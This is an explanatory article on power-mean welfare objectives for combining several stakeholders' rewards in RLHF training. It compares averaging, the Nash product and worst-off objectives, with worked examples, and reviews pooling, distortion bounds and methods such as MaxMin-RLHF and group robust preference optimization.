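# Power-mean welfare objectives for combining many stakeholders' rewards in AI training

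## What a power mean of stakeholder rewards is

A power-mean welfare objective combines the rewards of several people or groups into a single number, which an AI system is then trained to increase. Developers need some rule for combining rewards whenever one system serves people who want different things. The power mean has one adjustable parameter, p. At p = 1, the objective is the average of everyone's rewards. Lowering p below 1 gives more weight to the worse-off, so p is called the inequality-aversion parameter. At p = 0, the objective is the Nash product, which multiplies the rewards together. As p goes to minus infinity, only the reward of the worst-off counts.

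Economists developed this mathematics to compare distributions of income and wellbeing before it was used in AI. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 application to language models, in which Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned a model toward consensus among people with different preferences. Zhong and colleagues call each person or group with its own persistent preferences a "party". The more common word is "stakeholder", meaning anyone whose preferences enter the objective with their own reward function.

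### From comparisons to rewards

The rewards come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which scores any response. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it is the stage that uses human preferences.

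People find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one, so the data are mostly choices. Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model: the odds of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference of their rewards. In symbols, for responses y and y′ with rewards r(y) and r(y′),

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

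Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers fit the reward function by minimizing the sum of log(1 + exp(−gap)) over all recorded choices, where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. The last step of RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training.

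The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process, and warns against reading the fitted reward as an absolute measurement. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the model's predicted choices, so comparisons do not determine the zero point. This matters for power means because, for most values of p, the zero point can change which policy scores highest.

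Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons without recording who made them. This is pooling, and it treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth. Zhong and colleagues show what it can lose. Suppose half the population gives three responses the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data every pair of responses splits evenly, so a single reward model scores all three the same, and chance may pick an extreme response that leaves half the people with nothing. With the two groups kept apart, the middle response gives each of them 1/2, and both the Nash and the worst-off objective select it. (The average does not. All three responses average 1/2, so keeping the groups apart only helps if the rule that follows is sensitive to the spread.)

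Pooling is itself a way of aggregating preferences. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, with unlimited comparisons and a reward free to take any value for each response, the pooled Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a policy trained on pooled labels optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, and that when the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result does not reflect society's preferences.

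This implicit rule can rank responses differently from their average reward. Suppose 60% of people favour response y by a reward gap of 2, and 40% favour y′ by a gap of 4. The average reward is higher for y′, by 0.4. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out at large gaps, so the minority's stronger preference has little extra effect on the choices. As a result, y wins about 54% of the pooled comparisons, and the pooled reward model ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues show that, in general, pooled win rates cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average reward unless the link between gaps and choices is linear. Anyone who wants to maximise the average therefore has to make it an explicit objective, as with the Nash product.

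The alternative is to give each stakeholder a reward function and apply the Bradley–Terry model separately to each stakeholder's comparisons. A policy, such as a trained language model, then has a value for each stakeholder, which is that stakeholder's expected reward over the prompts the policy receives and the responses it gives. With n stakeholders, these values form a vector (v_1, …, v_n). Two such vectors can't always be ranked. If one policy gives (9, 9, 1) and another gives (4, 4, 4), neither is better for every stakeholder. Before training can proceed, someone must choose a function that turns each vector into one number.

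### The formula

The weighted power mean is such a function:

M_p(v; w) = (w_1 v_1^p + … + w_n v_n^p)^(1/p).

The values v_i must be positive. The weights w_i are positive and sum to 1. Equal weights of 1/n are the common default, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge is itself a normative choice. The expectation is taken separately for each stakeholder before the power mean is applied.

At p = 1 the exponents have no effect and the formula is the weighted average. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so its value is defined as a limit. For p close to 0, v^p is close to 1 + p·ln v, and the expression tends to exp(w_1 ln v_1 + … + w_n ln v_n), which is the product of the v_i^(w_i). With equal weights this is the n-th root of the plain product, so maximizing one maximizes the other. For the limit at minus infinity, let m be the smallest value. Factoring m out of the bracket leaves weighted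 ratios (v_i/m)^p, each of which tends to zero unless v_i equals m. The bracket therefore tends to a constant, and because 1/p goes to zero, the bracket raised to the power 1/p tends to 1. The limit is m, the reward of the worst-off stakeholder, and it doesn't depend on the weights.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, prove that the power mean never decreases as p rises and always lies between the smallest and the largest value. Lowering p therefore reduces the power mean of unequal rewards but doesn't change it when all rewards are equal. If any stakeholder gets nothing, the power mean is zero whenever p is 0 or less. In the pair Pardeshi and colleagues use as an illustration, (3, 0) has a higher average than (1, 1), but its power mean is zero at these values of p, while that of (1, 1) is still 1.

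*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) derives the power-mean family from five conditions. Raising anyone's value raises welfare, relabelling the stakeholders changes nothing, and welfare varies continuously. Stakeholders who fare the same under two policies have no effect on which policy ranks higher, and multiplying everyone's value by a common factor preserves the ranking. By a theorem of Debreu and Gorman, only power means and increasing transformations of them satisfy all five. Two more conditions, that doubling every value doubles welfare and that welfare is 1 when everyone's value is 1, fix the scale and leave only the power mean itself. The condition about unaffected stakeholders is the most open to dispute. Objectives that weight people by their rank from worst-off to best-off violate it, so they fall outside the family.

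The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle limits p to at most 1, which nothing so far has done. It says that moving reward from better-off to worse-off stakeholders, with the average unchanged, never lowers welfare. For example, shifting 2 from the first stakeholder to the third turns the reward vector (9, 9, 1) into (7, 9, 3). At p = 0 the power mean rises from 4.3 to 5.7, and at p = 1 it stays at 6.3. At p = 2 it falls from 7.4 to 6.8, which violates the principle. Cousins proves that the principle holds only for p ≤ 1. That range still includes everything from the plain average to exclusive concern for the worst-off.

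### Three policies and three stakeholders

Suppose stakeholders A, B and C have equal weight, and training could produce any of three policies. Policy X gives them rewards of (9, 9, 1), policy Y gives (6, 6, 3), and policy Z gives (4, 4, 4). Switching from any one of these policies to another makes at least one stakeholder worse off.

| p | X (9, 9, 1) | Y (6, 6, 3) | Z (4, 4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
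| 1 | 6.33 | 5.00 | 4.00 | X |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 4.89 | 4.00 | X |
| 0 | 4.33 | 4.76 | 4.00 | Y |
| −1 | 2.45 | 4.50 | 4.00 | Y |
| −5 | 1.25 | 3.69 | 4.00 | Z |
| −∞ | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | Z |

Moving from policy X to policy Y lowers A's and B's rewards by 3 each and raises C's by 2. This reduces the total, so X has the highest power mean at p = 1. X stays highest until p falls to about 0.21, where it ties with Y. Y is then highest until p falls to about −3.1. Below that, Z is highest, though compared with Y it lowers A's and B's rewards by another 2 each and raises C's by only 1.

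The switching points depend on the vectors in this example, and with some other vectors the same policy would win at every p. The example shows that people who agree on all nine values can still disagree about which policy to train if they choose different exponents p.

### Whose preferences drive training

A training run does not choose from a list of finished policies. It changes the current policy in small steps, so what matters in practice is how much the objective gains when one stakeholder's value goes up a little. Differentiate the formula with respect to v_i. The outer power contributes (1/p)(w_1 v_1^p + … + w_n v_n^p)^(1/p − 1), and the inner term contributes w_i p v_i^(p−1). The two factors of p cancel, and the bracket raised to 1/p − 1 is M^(1−p), where M is the current power mean. So

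∂M/∂v_i = w_i (v_i / M)^(p−1).

This is the marginal weight of stakeholder i. By the chain rule, training pushes the policy in the sum of the directions that would help each stakeholder, each multiplied by that stakeholder's marginal weight. At any given moment, training on a power mean is therefore equivalent to training on a weighted average of rewards. Unlike in a plain average, the weights change as the policy changes.

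At p = 1 the exponent is zero, so every stakeholder keeps the weight w_i regardless of their value. Below 1 the exponent is negative, so a stakeholder whose value is below the power mean counts for more than w_i, and one whose value is above it counts for less. If the current policy is X, C holds a third of the total marginal weight at p = 1, 60% at p = 0.5, 82% at p = 0 and 98% at p = −1. At p = 0, one more unit for C is worth as much as nine more for A. Under policy Y the stakeholders' values are closer together, so C's share rises less, to half at p = 0 and two thirds at p = −1. Under Z everyone has the same value, so each stakeholder holds a third of the weight for any p.

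Given the stakeholders' current values, p determines how much each one's preferences influence training. If a developer picks p = −1 and starts from something like X, the model is at first trained almost entirely on C's comparisons. A and B regain influence if C's value improves, but C's influence stays the same if C's value can't improve because the model is unable to produce what C wants. C's greater influence also means that an error in C's fitted reward function affects the trained model more than an equal error in A's or B's.

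### Losses and malfare

Much of machine learning minimizes losses, such as error rates or the log-loss used to train reward models, instead of maximizing rewards. For this case, Cousins defines malfare, a power mean of the stakeholders' losses that training should minimize. Applied to losses, the transfer principle requires that shifting loss away from those who bear the most never increases malfare, so p must be at least 1. Setting p = 1 still gives the average, but the worst-off objective is now at plus infinity, where malfare equals the largest loss.

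The second definition is needed because power means require values that are not negative, so one cannot simply call the negative of a loss a reward and maximize welfare as before. One can add a constant b and use b minus the loss, but the choice of b then affects how the objective trades one group's loss against another's. For example, suppose one model gives two groups losses of 4 and 16, and a second model gives both groups a loss of 11. With b = 20, the rewards are (16, 4) and (9, 9), and the Nash objective selects the second model. With b = 40 and the same losses, the rewards are (36, 24) and (29, 29), and it selects the first. As b grows, the rewards become nearly equal relative to their size, all the marginal weights tend to w_i, and the objective approaches the plain average whatever the value of p. For losses without an upper limit, such as the log-loss, no b is large enough to keep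 every reward positive. Cousins concludes that only the average and the worst-off objectives carry over from losses to rewards, and that everywhere in between, the loss and reward versions are different objectives.

The same paper tests malfare in an experiment. Cousins trained a linear classifier to predict from census-style records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with five racial groups as stakeholders weighted by their share of the data, and raised p from 1 to 32. The data were 85% white, and at p = 1 the classifier did poorly for small and marginalized groups. As p rose, training losses mostly went up for the white and Asian-Pacific Islander groups and mostly went down for the others. The Black group, 9.6% of the data, improved first. The Native American group had even higher losses but made up only 1% of the data, and it improved sharply only at larger p. The marginal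 weight explains this order, because the Native American group had about a tenth of the Black group's weight and needed a higher exponent before its larger losses outweighed its smaller size. With only a few hundred people in the smallest groups to fit the classifier to, the gains on training data did not fully carry over to new data, and the gap widened as p rose.

### Names for the parameter

Power means are also called generalized means or isoelastic welfare functions, and their parameter has even more names. Atkinson's index of inequality uses ε = 1 − p and measures the fraction by which a power mean falls below the average because of inequality. In the example above, at p = 0, policy X loses 32% of its average of 6.33 and policy Y loses 5% of its average of 5, so Y ranks higher. Alpha-fairness, a criterion for sharing capacity in communication networks, scores an allocation by the sum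 of v_i^(1−α)/(1−α), or of ln v_i at α = 1, and ranks allocations exactly as a power mean with p = 1 − α does. In federated learning, which trains one model across many devices or institutions that keep their data to themselves, one objective raises each participant's loss to the power q + 1, which makes it a malfare with p = q + 1.

| Parameter | Relation to p | Average | Nash | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
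| p in Cousins, for rewards | p | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| α in Zhong and colleagues | α = p | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| ε in Atkinson's index | ε = 1 − p | 0 | 1 | +∞ |
| α in alpha-fairness | α = 1 − p | 0 | 1 | +∞ |
| q in federated learning, for losses | q = p − 1 | 0 | none | +∞ |

The letter α causes the most confusion, because setting α = 1 means maximizing the average under one convention and the Nash product under the other. Some papers also mislabel p = +∞. For rewards, the power mean at p = +∞ is the reward of the best-off stakeholder alone, which no fairness principle recommends. Pardeshi and colleagues list it as egalitarian, which would be right for losses, and Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, call it fully utilitarian, which describes p = 1.

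## The case for maximizing the average

At p = 1, a one-unit gain counts the same whoever receives it. In the earlier example, switching from policy X to policy Y makes two stakeholders lose more than the third gains. Someone who favours the average sees no reason to switch, because a unit of reward matters as much to the people who lose it as to the person who gains it. Anyone who wants a lower p has to explain why one person's unit should count for more than another's.

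### Harsanyi's argument

The economist John Harsanyi gave averaging its best-known defence in 1955. His theorem assumes that every stakeholder's rewards are expected utilities, meaning that between any two gambles, the stakeholder prefers the one with the higher expected reward. It also assumes that society's own ranking of policies obeys the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two policies whenever every stakeholder is. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' values. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the theorem to justify limiting AI training objectives to weighted sums.

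The indifference condition implies that social welfare depends only on the vector of stakeholders' values. Suppose we follow one policy with probability q and another the rest of the time. Each stakeholder's value is then the average of their values under the two policies, weighted by q and 1 − q. Because society also maximizes expected utility, social welfare is the average of the two policies' welfares with the same weights. Only a linear function, plus perhaps a constant, has this property for every mixture.

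Critics usually attack the premise that society should treat risk as an individual does. In the earlier example from Zhong and colleagues, the two extreme responses are equally good for society, since each gives a different half of the population everything and the other half nothing. Under Harsanyi's axioms, a coin toss between them is then as good as either one. The Nash and worst-off objectives rank the coin toss higher, because it gives both halves an expected reward of 1/2. Anyone who finds the coin toss fairer has a reason to reject the premise.

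The theorem also leaves the weights open, so equal weights need a separate argument. It applies to fitted rewards only if they are expected utilities. A Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently a person picks one response over another. Fitting it does not ensure that this person would value a guaranteed reward of 1/2 as much as an even chance of 1 or 0.

### One reward function and ordinary training

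Averaging is also easy to carry out. The average of the stakeholders' expected rewards equals the expectation of their average reward:

w_1 E[r_1(y)] + … + w_n E[r_n(y)] = E[w_1 r_1(y) + … + w_n r_n(y)].

A developer can therefore score each response with the sum of the stakeholders' reward models and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. This doesn't work for other values of p. In the coin toss between A and C, the Nash objective is 1/2 when computed from expected rewards, but scoring each response separately gives 0 for both A and C, and so an average of 0.

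In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give another argument, based on the fact that comparisons do not fix the zero point of anyone's rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. For example, suppose one response gives two people rewards of (5, 1) and another gives them (2, 3). The average favours the first response, while the Nash and worst-off objectives favour the second. Adding 10 to all of the second person's rewards changes the pairs to (5, 11) and (2, 13). The average still favours the first response, but the other two objectives switch from the second response to the first.

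This rules out the Nash and worst-off objectives only if comparisons are the sole evidence about rewards. If everyone agrees on a zero point, such as each stakeholder's reward under the reference policy, the ambiguity disappears.

### Why pooling is not averaging

These arguments support an explicit average of separate reward functions. Ordinary RLHF pools comparisons instead. Pooling and averaging can still agree. In the example of Zhong and colleagues, both leave A, B and C tied, and only an inequality-averse rule puts B above A and C. (Even that rule, applied to expected rewards, is indifferent between B and the coin toss.)

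When some people's preferences are stronger than others', a reward model trained on pooled preferences can rank responses differently from their average reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that in RLHF such a model ranks responses by their average win rate, or Borda count. At the best fit, a small change in one response's reward can't reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues show that this requires the model's predicted win rate for that response to equal its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the fitted reward, so the response with the higher win rate gets the higher reward.

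In a summarization example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user give short, medium and long summaries rewards of (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of pooled comparisons against either alternative, so the pooled reward model ranks them first despite their lower average. This is a failure if the goal is to maximize the average (p = 1), but the worst-off objective also selects medium summaries, because the third type gets no reward from short or long ones.

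Borda count also depends on which responses the developer includes in the comparisons. In another of their examples, two equally common types give three responses rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average, and the pooled model ranks it first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses. At 4%, the model ranks the first response above the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons.

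Shirali and colleagues found the same two problems in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for the four answers from the responses of Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning. The answer that Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average reward favoured a different one. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

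Pooling people's comparisons sometimes recovers the ranking by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does when people's departures from the average reward follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every response and are independent across responses. Disagreement then acts like ordinary noise. The condition fails when one response divides people much more than another, which is when the choice of p matters most. Whenever it fails, maximizing the average requires recording something about who made each comparison.

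### How much average reward pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion. Distortion is the highest average reward that any permitted policy could attain, divided by the average reward of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that the trained policy may attain only a fifth of the possible average. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably people choose the response they prefer. When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, the largest possible gap, a person picks the better response 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5.

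Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and about 2.5% of people get a reward of 1 from one special response and 0 from every other response, while everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from every other. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every pair of responses splits evenly. The special response has 2.5 times the average reward of any other, but it can't be identified from the comparisons.

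Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains this bound. It trains a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game, and the method does not maximize the Nash product.)

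Pooled RLHF has higher distortion. Without a limit on drift from the reference policy, its distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in β. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. The proof uses three responses, here called the favourite, the fallback and the niche response. Almost everyone gets 1 from the favourite, 1/β from the fallback and 0 from the niche response. A tiny minority gets 1 from the niche response and 0 from the other two.

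Nearly all the comparisons involve the favourite, which almost always wins. Because of the minority, the niche response beats the favourite slightly more often than the fallback does, so the pooled reward model ranks the niche response above the fallback. This ranking does no harm if training can move the policy to the favourite. But if the reference policy almost never produces the favourite, and the limit on drift keeps it rare, training moves the policy towards the niche response rather than the fallback.

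With β = 10 and a minority of one person in 5,000, the fallback's average reward is 0.1, which is 500 times the niche response's 0.0002. But this result requires the favourite to be about 21,000 times as common in the comparison data as either of the others, and almost absent from the model's own output.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the original paper, traces the exponential growth to this mismatch. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning that fitted rewards cannot exceed a set limit. For a representative range of drift penalties, the paper finds that distortion grows as β times B, up to logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same,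 distortion is of order β, within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee.

Developers can come close to this condition by collecting comparisons between responses sampled from the model they are about to train. Reusing comparisons of another model's responses can violate the condition. Given this reply, pooled RLHF looks like a tolerable approximation to averaging under good conditions, but some loss is unavoidable, and at β = 10 it can still be a factor of five.

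### Averaging as linear optimization

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from a separate reward function for each person and show that maximizing the average is a linear problem. They assume that person n's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, with weight vector θ_n. The model chooses between pairs of responses. Its "impact", ψ, is the average amount by which its choices raise or lower each feature compared with choosing at random. Person n's welfare is the inner product θ_n · ψ, so average welfare is the inner product of the average weights with ψ.

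Welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters but a linear function of its impact. With finitely many choice problems, the attainable impacts form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Maximizing the average means going as far as possible within the polytope in the direction of the average weights, so the best point is a corner.

In the same framework, pooled RLHF has the same effect as picking a random labeller for each question and following that person's choice, provided the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. As people's choices become fully consistent, the result depends only on which side each person takes, while an explicit average also counts how strongly they care.

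One study used 15 features to model the individual preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model responses. Even under the policy with the highest average welfare, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The 15 features simplify people's preferences, so it is uncertain how many people a real system would harm. But the result shows that this harm can arise with real preferences as well as in constructed examples.

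### The neglected minority

A policy can therefore have a high average and still serve a minority badly, as policy X does. Halpern and colleagues give a case in which one response gives everyone 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both responses average 2, so maximizing the average ranks them equally. Someone who thinks the first is better has to reject p = 1.

One reply to critics of averaging is that much of the neglect they attribute to it comes from pooling, or fitting one reward model to conflicting preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls this "preference averaging". Separating the preferences during reward learning raised alignment accuracy in a controlled setting from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-aligned groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This supports keeping stakeholders'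 preferences apart, which proponents of maximizing the average also want to do.

Maximizing an explicit average can protect a minority whose interests are overlooked when comparisons are pooled. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the reward of 80% of users by one unit each and raises the reward of the other 20% by ten units each. Pooled comparisons would favor leaving it out, but including it raises the average reward by 1.2 units. They also warn that a system that responds to the intensity of preferences may end up catering to the people with the most extreme ones.

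Supporters of averaging can also argue that a lower p counts disadvantage twice. A grant of $1,000 helps a poor student more than a rich one, and if rewards measure benefit correctly, the poor student's reward already reflects this. This is a good answer when money or another resource is unequal, but it does not meet the objection in Halpern and colleagues' example, where the rewards themselves are unequal.

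Some systems can avoid part of the conflict by giving different groups different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that a guarantee about the population's average reward doesn't extend to subgroups. Its method learns one policy that can vary its responses by a user's group memberships and gives every group its own distortion guarantee, even when groups overlap. In a test with human ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback. But the method only helps if the system knows which groups a user belongs to and if people don't all have to share the same response.

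Someone who maximizes the average can also set a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize the average subject to such a floor, which keeps the problem linear. The solution is the same as maximizing a weighted average with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. On the annotator data, the floors removed the worst harms. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, mostly because protecting a small number of people considerably lowered everyone else's welfare.

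A floor is a large concession, however, because equal gains no longer count equally once someone would fall below it. Maximizing the average also doesn't determine how high the floor should be. If it is set at the highest level that a policy can guarantee to everyone, the only policies that meet it are those that maximize the worst-off stakeholder's reward, and the average is used only to break ties among them.

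## The case for maximizing the worst-off stakeholder's reward

The worst-off objective, which selects policy Z in the earlier example, protects people whom an average can neglect, however few they are. Suppose 1% of users have a reward of 5, and a change to the policy cuts it to zero. An average weighted by group size falls by 0.05, so a gain of 0.06 for everybody else would justify the change. Under the worst-off objective, no gain for the others can justify it. This objective also ignores weights, so a developer doesn't need to know how many people belong to each group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* argues that a fair objective must not systematically disadvantage any group by its construction. An average weighted by size arguably fails that test, since a small group has little effect on training.

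The philosopher John Rawls made a related argument about political institutions. He held that people who had to choose their society's rules without knowing their own place in it would guard against the worst position. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend maximizing the average, but in his version each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone. He and Rawls disagree partly about whether people who know nothing about their chances should treat every position as equally likely.

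### A guarantee for every mix of users

A developer who doesn't know who will use a model faces a similar choice. Suppose the stakeholders are types of user, and type i makes up a share α_i of all users. The average reward is then α_1 v_1 + … + α_n v_n. Its lowest value over all possible shares is the reward of the worst-off type:

min over α of (α_1 v_1 + … + α_n v_n) = min(v_1, …, v_n).

Maximizing the worst-off stakeholder's reward is the same as maximizing the average reward for the least favourable mix of users. Let m be the smallest of the values v_i. Every v_i is at least m and the user types' shares sum to 1, so no mix can have an average below m. If all users belong to the worst-off type, the average is exactly m. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this equivalence in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, and agnostic federated learning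 offers the same guarantee.

Even someone who cares only about the average could therefore choose the worst-off objective as insurance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the mix of users is. If C's share of users is c, the average reward is 9 − 8c under policy X, 6 − 3c under Y and 4 under Z. X has the highest average while c is below 60%, Y between 60% and two thirds, and Z only above that. A developer who is sure that C makes up at most half of users can guarantee an average of at least 5 with X, so the insurance argument gives no reason to pick Z. The fairness argument still favours Z, even if the developer knows that C is one user in a thousand.

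### Why MaxMin-RLHF separates the rewards

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the worst-off objective to language models. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model.

A pooled reward model tends to be less accurate for a group that supplied less of the data. Suppose a group with 80% of the data prefers response y to y′ 90% of the time, and a group with the other 20% prefers y 10% of the time. In the pooled data, y wins 74% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.0 between y and y′. The majority's gap is 2.2 and the minority's is −2.2, so the pooled gap is off by 1.2 for the majority and by 3.2 for the minority.

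Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They measure how much two groups differ by the total variation distance between their preferences, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two groups assign to any event. For a sufficiently distinctive group, they compare the policy from pooled RLHF with the best policy for that group alone, scoring both by the group's own reward minus the penalty for drift from the reference policy. The pooled policy's score is lower by at least an amount that grows as the group differs more from the others and as its share of the data shrinks.

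Like the earlier criticisms of pooling, this result supports an explicit average of separate reward functions as much as it supports the worst-off objective. When groups want incompatible things, no shared policy, including the one that maximizes the lowest reward, can give every group what it could have had alone. Choosing the worst-off objective rests on a separate premise, the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which society should maximize the lowest individual utility.

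### Finding the groups and training on the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group, but the data may show only which user made each comparison. The method therefore learns the groups and the reward models together, by a procedure called expectation-maximization. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one rough reward model for each. Two steps then alternate:

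1. For each user, compute the probability that each reward model gives to all of that user's recorded choices, and assign the user to the model with the highest probability.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the users assigned to it.

For example, if one model gives a user's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.34. If another model gives the same choices probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.14, so the user joins the first model's group. The procedure stops when the assignments stop changing.

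Policy training also runs in a loop. In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy and finds the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the drift penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each change. The lowest group gets all the marginal weight, and that group may change from one round to the next. Finding it requires comparing reward levels across groups, so the fitted rewards need a common zero point, which preference comparisons alone don't provide.

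Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by having GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of the comparisons came from a majority that preferred positive reviews, and the rest came from a minority that preferred short ones. Pooled RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The test shows that pooled RLHF can fail to satisfy both groups even when their preferences barely conflict, but it provides little evidence about how MaxMin-RLHF performs when one group's gain is another's loss.

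A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 to simulate the human users. Each of three datasets combined two groups with different preferences, and each group had 30 training users and 10 test users. The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds. The pooled reward model did badly when the groups were unequal in size. On the first dataset, with ten majority users for each minority user, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

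The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 judged the comparisons by the first group's preferences and then by the second group's. The second group is the minority in the last row.

| Training | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Pooled, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
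| Pooled, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 10:1 pooled model. However, the MaxMin-RLHF models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 pooled model is the fairer comparison. Against that model, the gains are 0.8 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone, although all six are positive. The experiments also lack a baseline that averages the separate reward models, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the groups and how much from maximizing the lowest reward.

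### Raising the weight of the group with the highest loss

Group robust preference optimization uses no separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which derives rewards from the policy itself. A response's implied reward is higher the more the policy has raised its probability above the reference policy's. DPO trains the policy to minimize the log-loss of predicting people's choices from these implied rewards. Ramesh and colleagues compute this loss separately for each group and minimize the largest one, which is the malfare at p = +∞.

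The method keeps a weight for each group and alternates between updating the weights and the policy. Each step draws one comparison at random and multiplies the weight of its group by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size. It then rescales all the weights to sum to 1 and updates the policy to reduce the loss on that comparison, with a step size proportional to the group's new weight. A correction for group size keeps groups with little data from being disadvantaged. If two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.7 and 0.5, then with η = 0.1 the first group's weight is about 2.7 times the second's after each has been updated 50 times. The weights are a candidate for the least favourable user mix, and they shift towards whichever group the policy currently fits worst.

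When the loss is convex, as it is when training changes only the model's last layer, the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. The proof does not cover training a whole language model.

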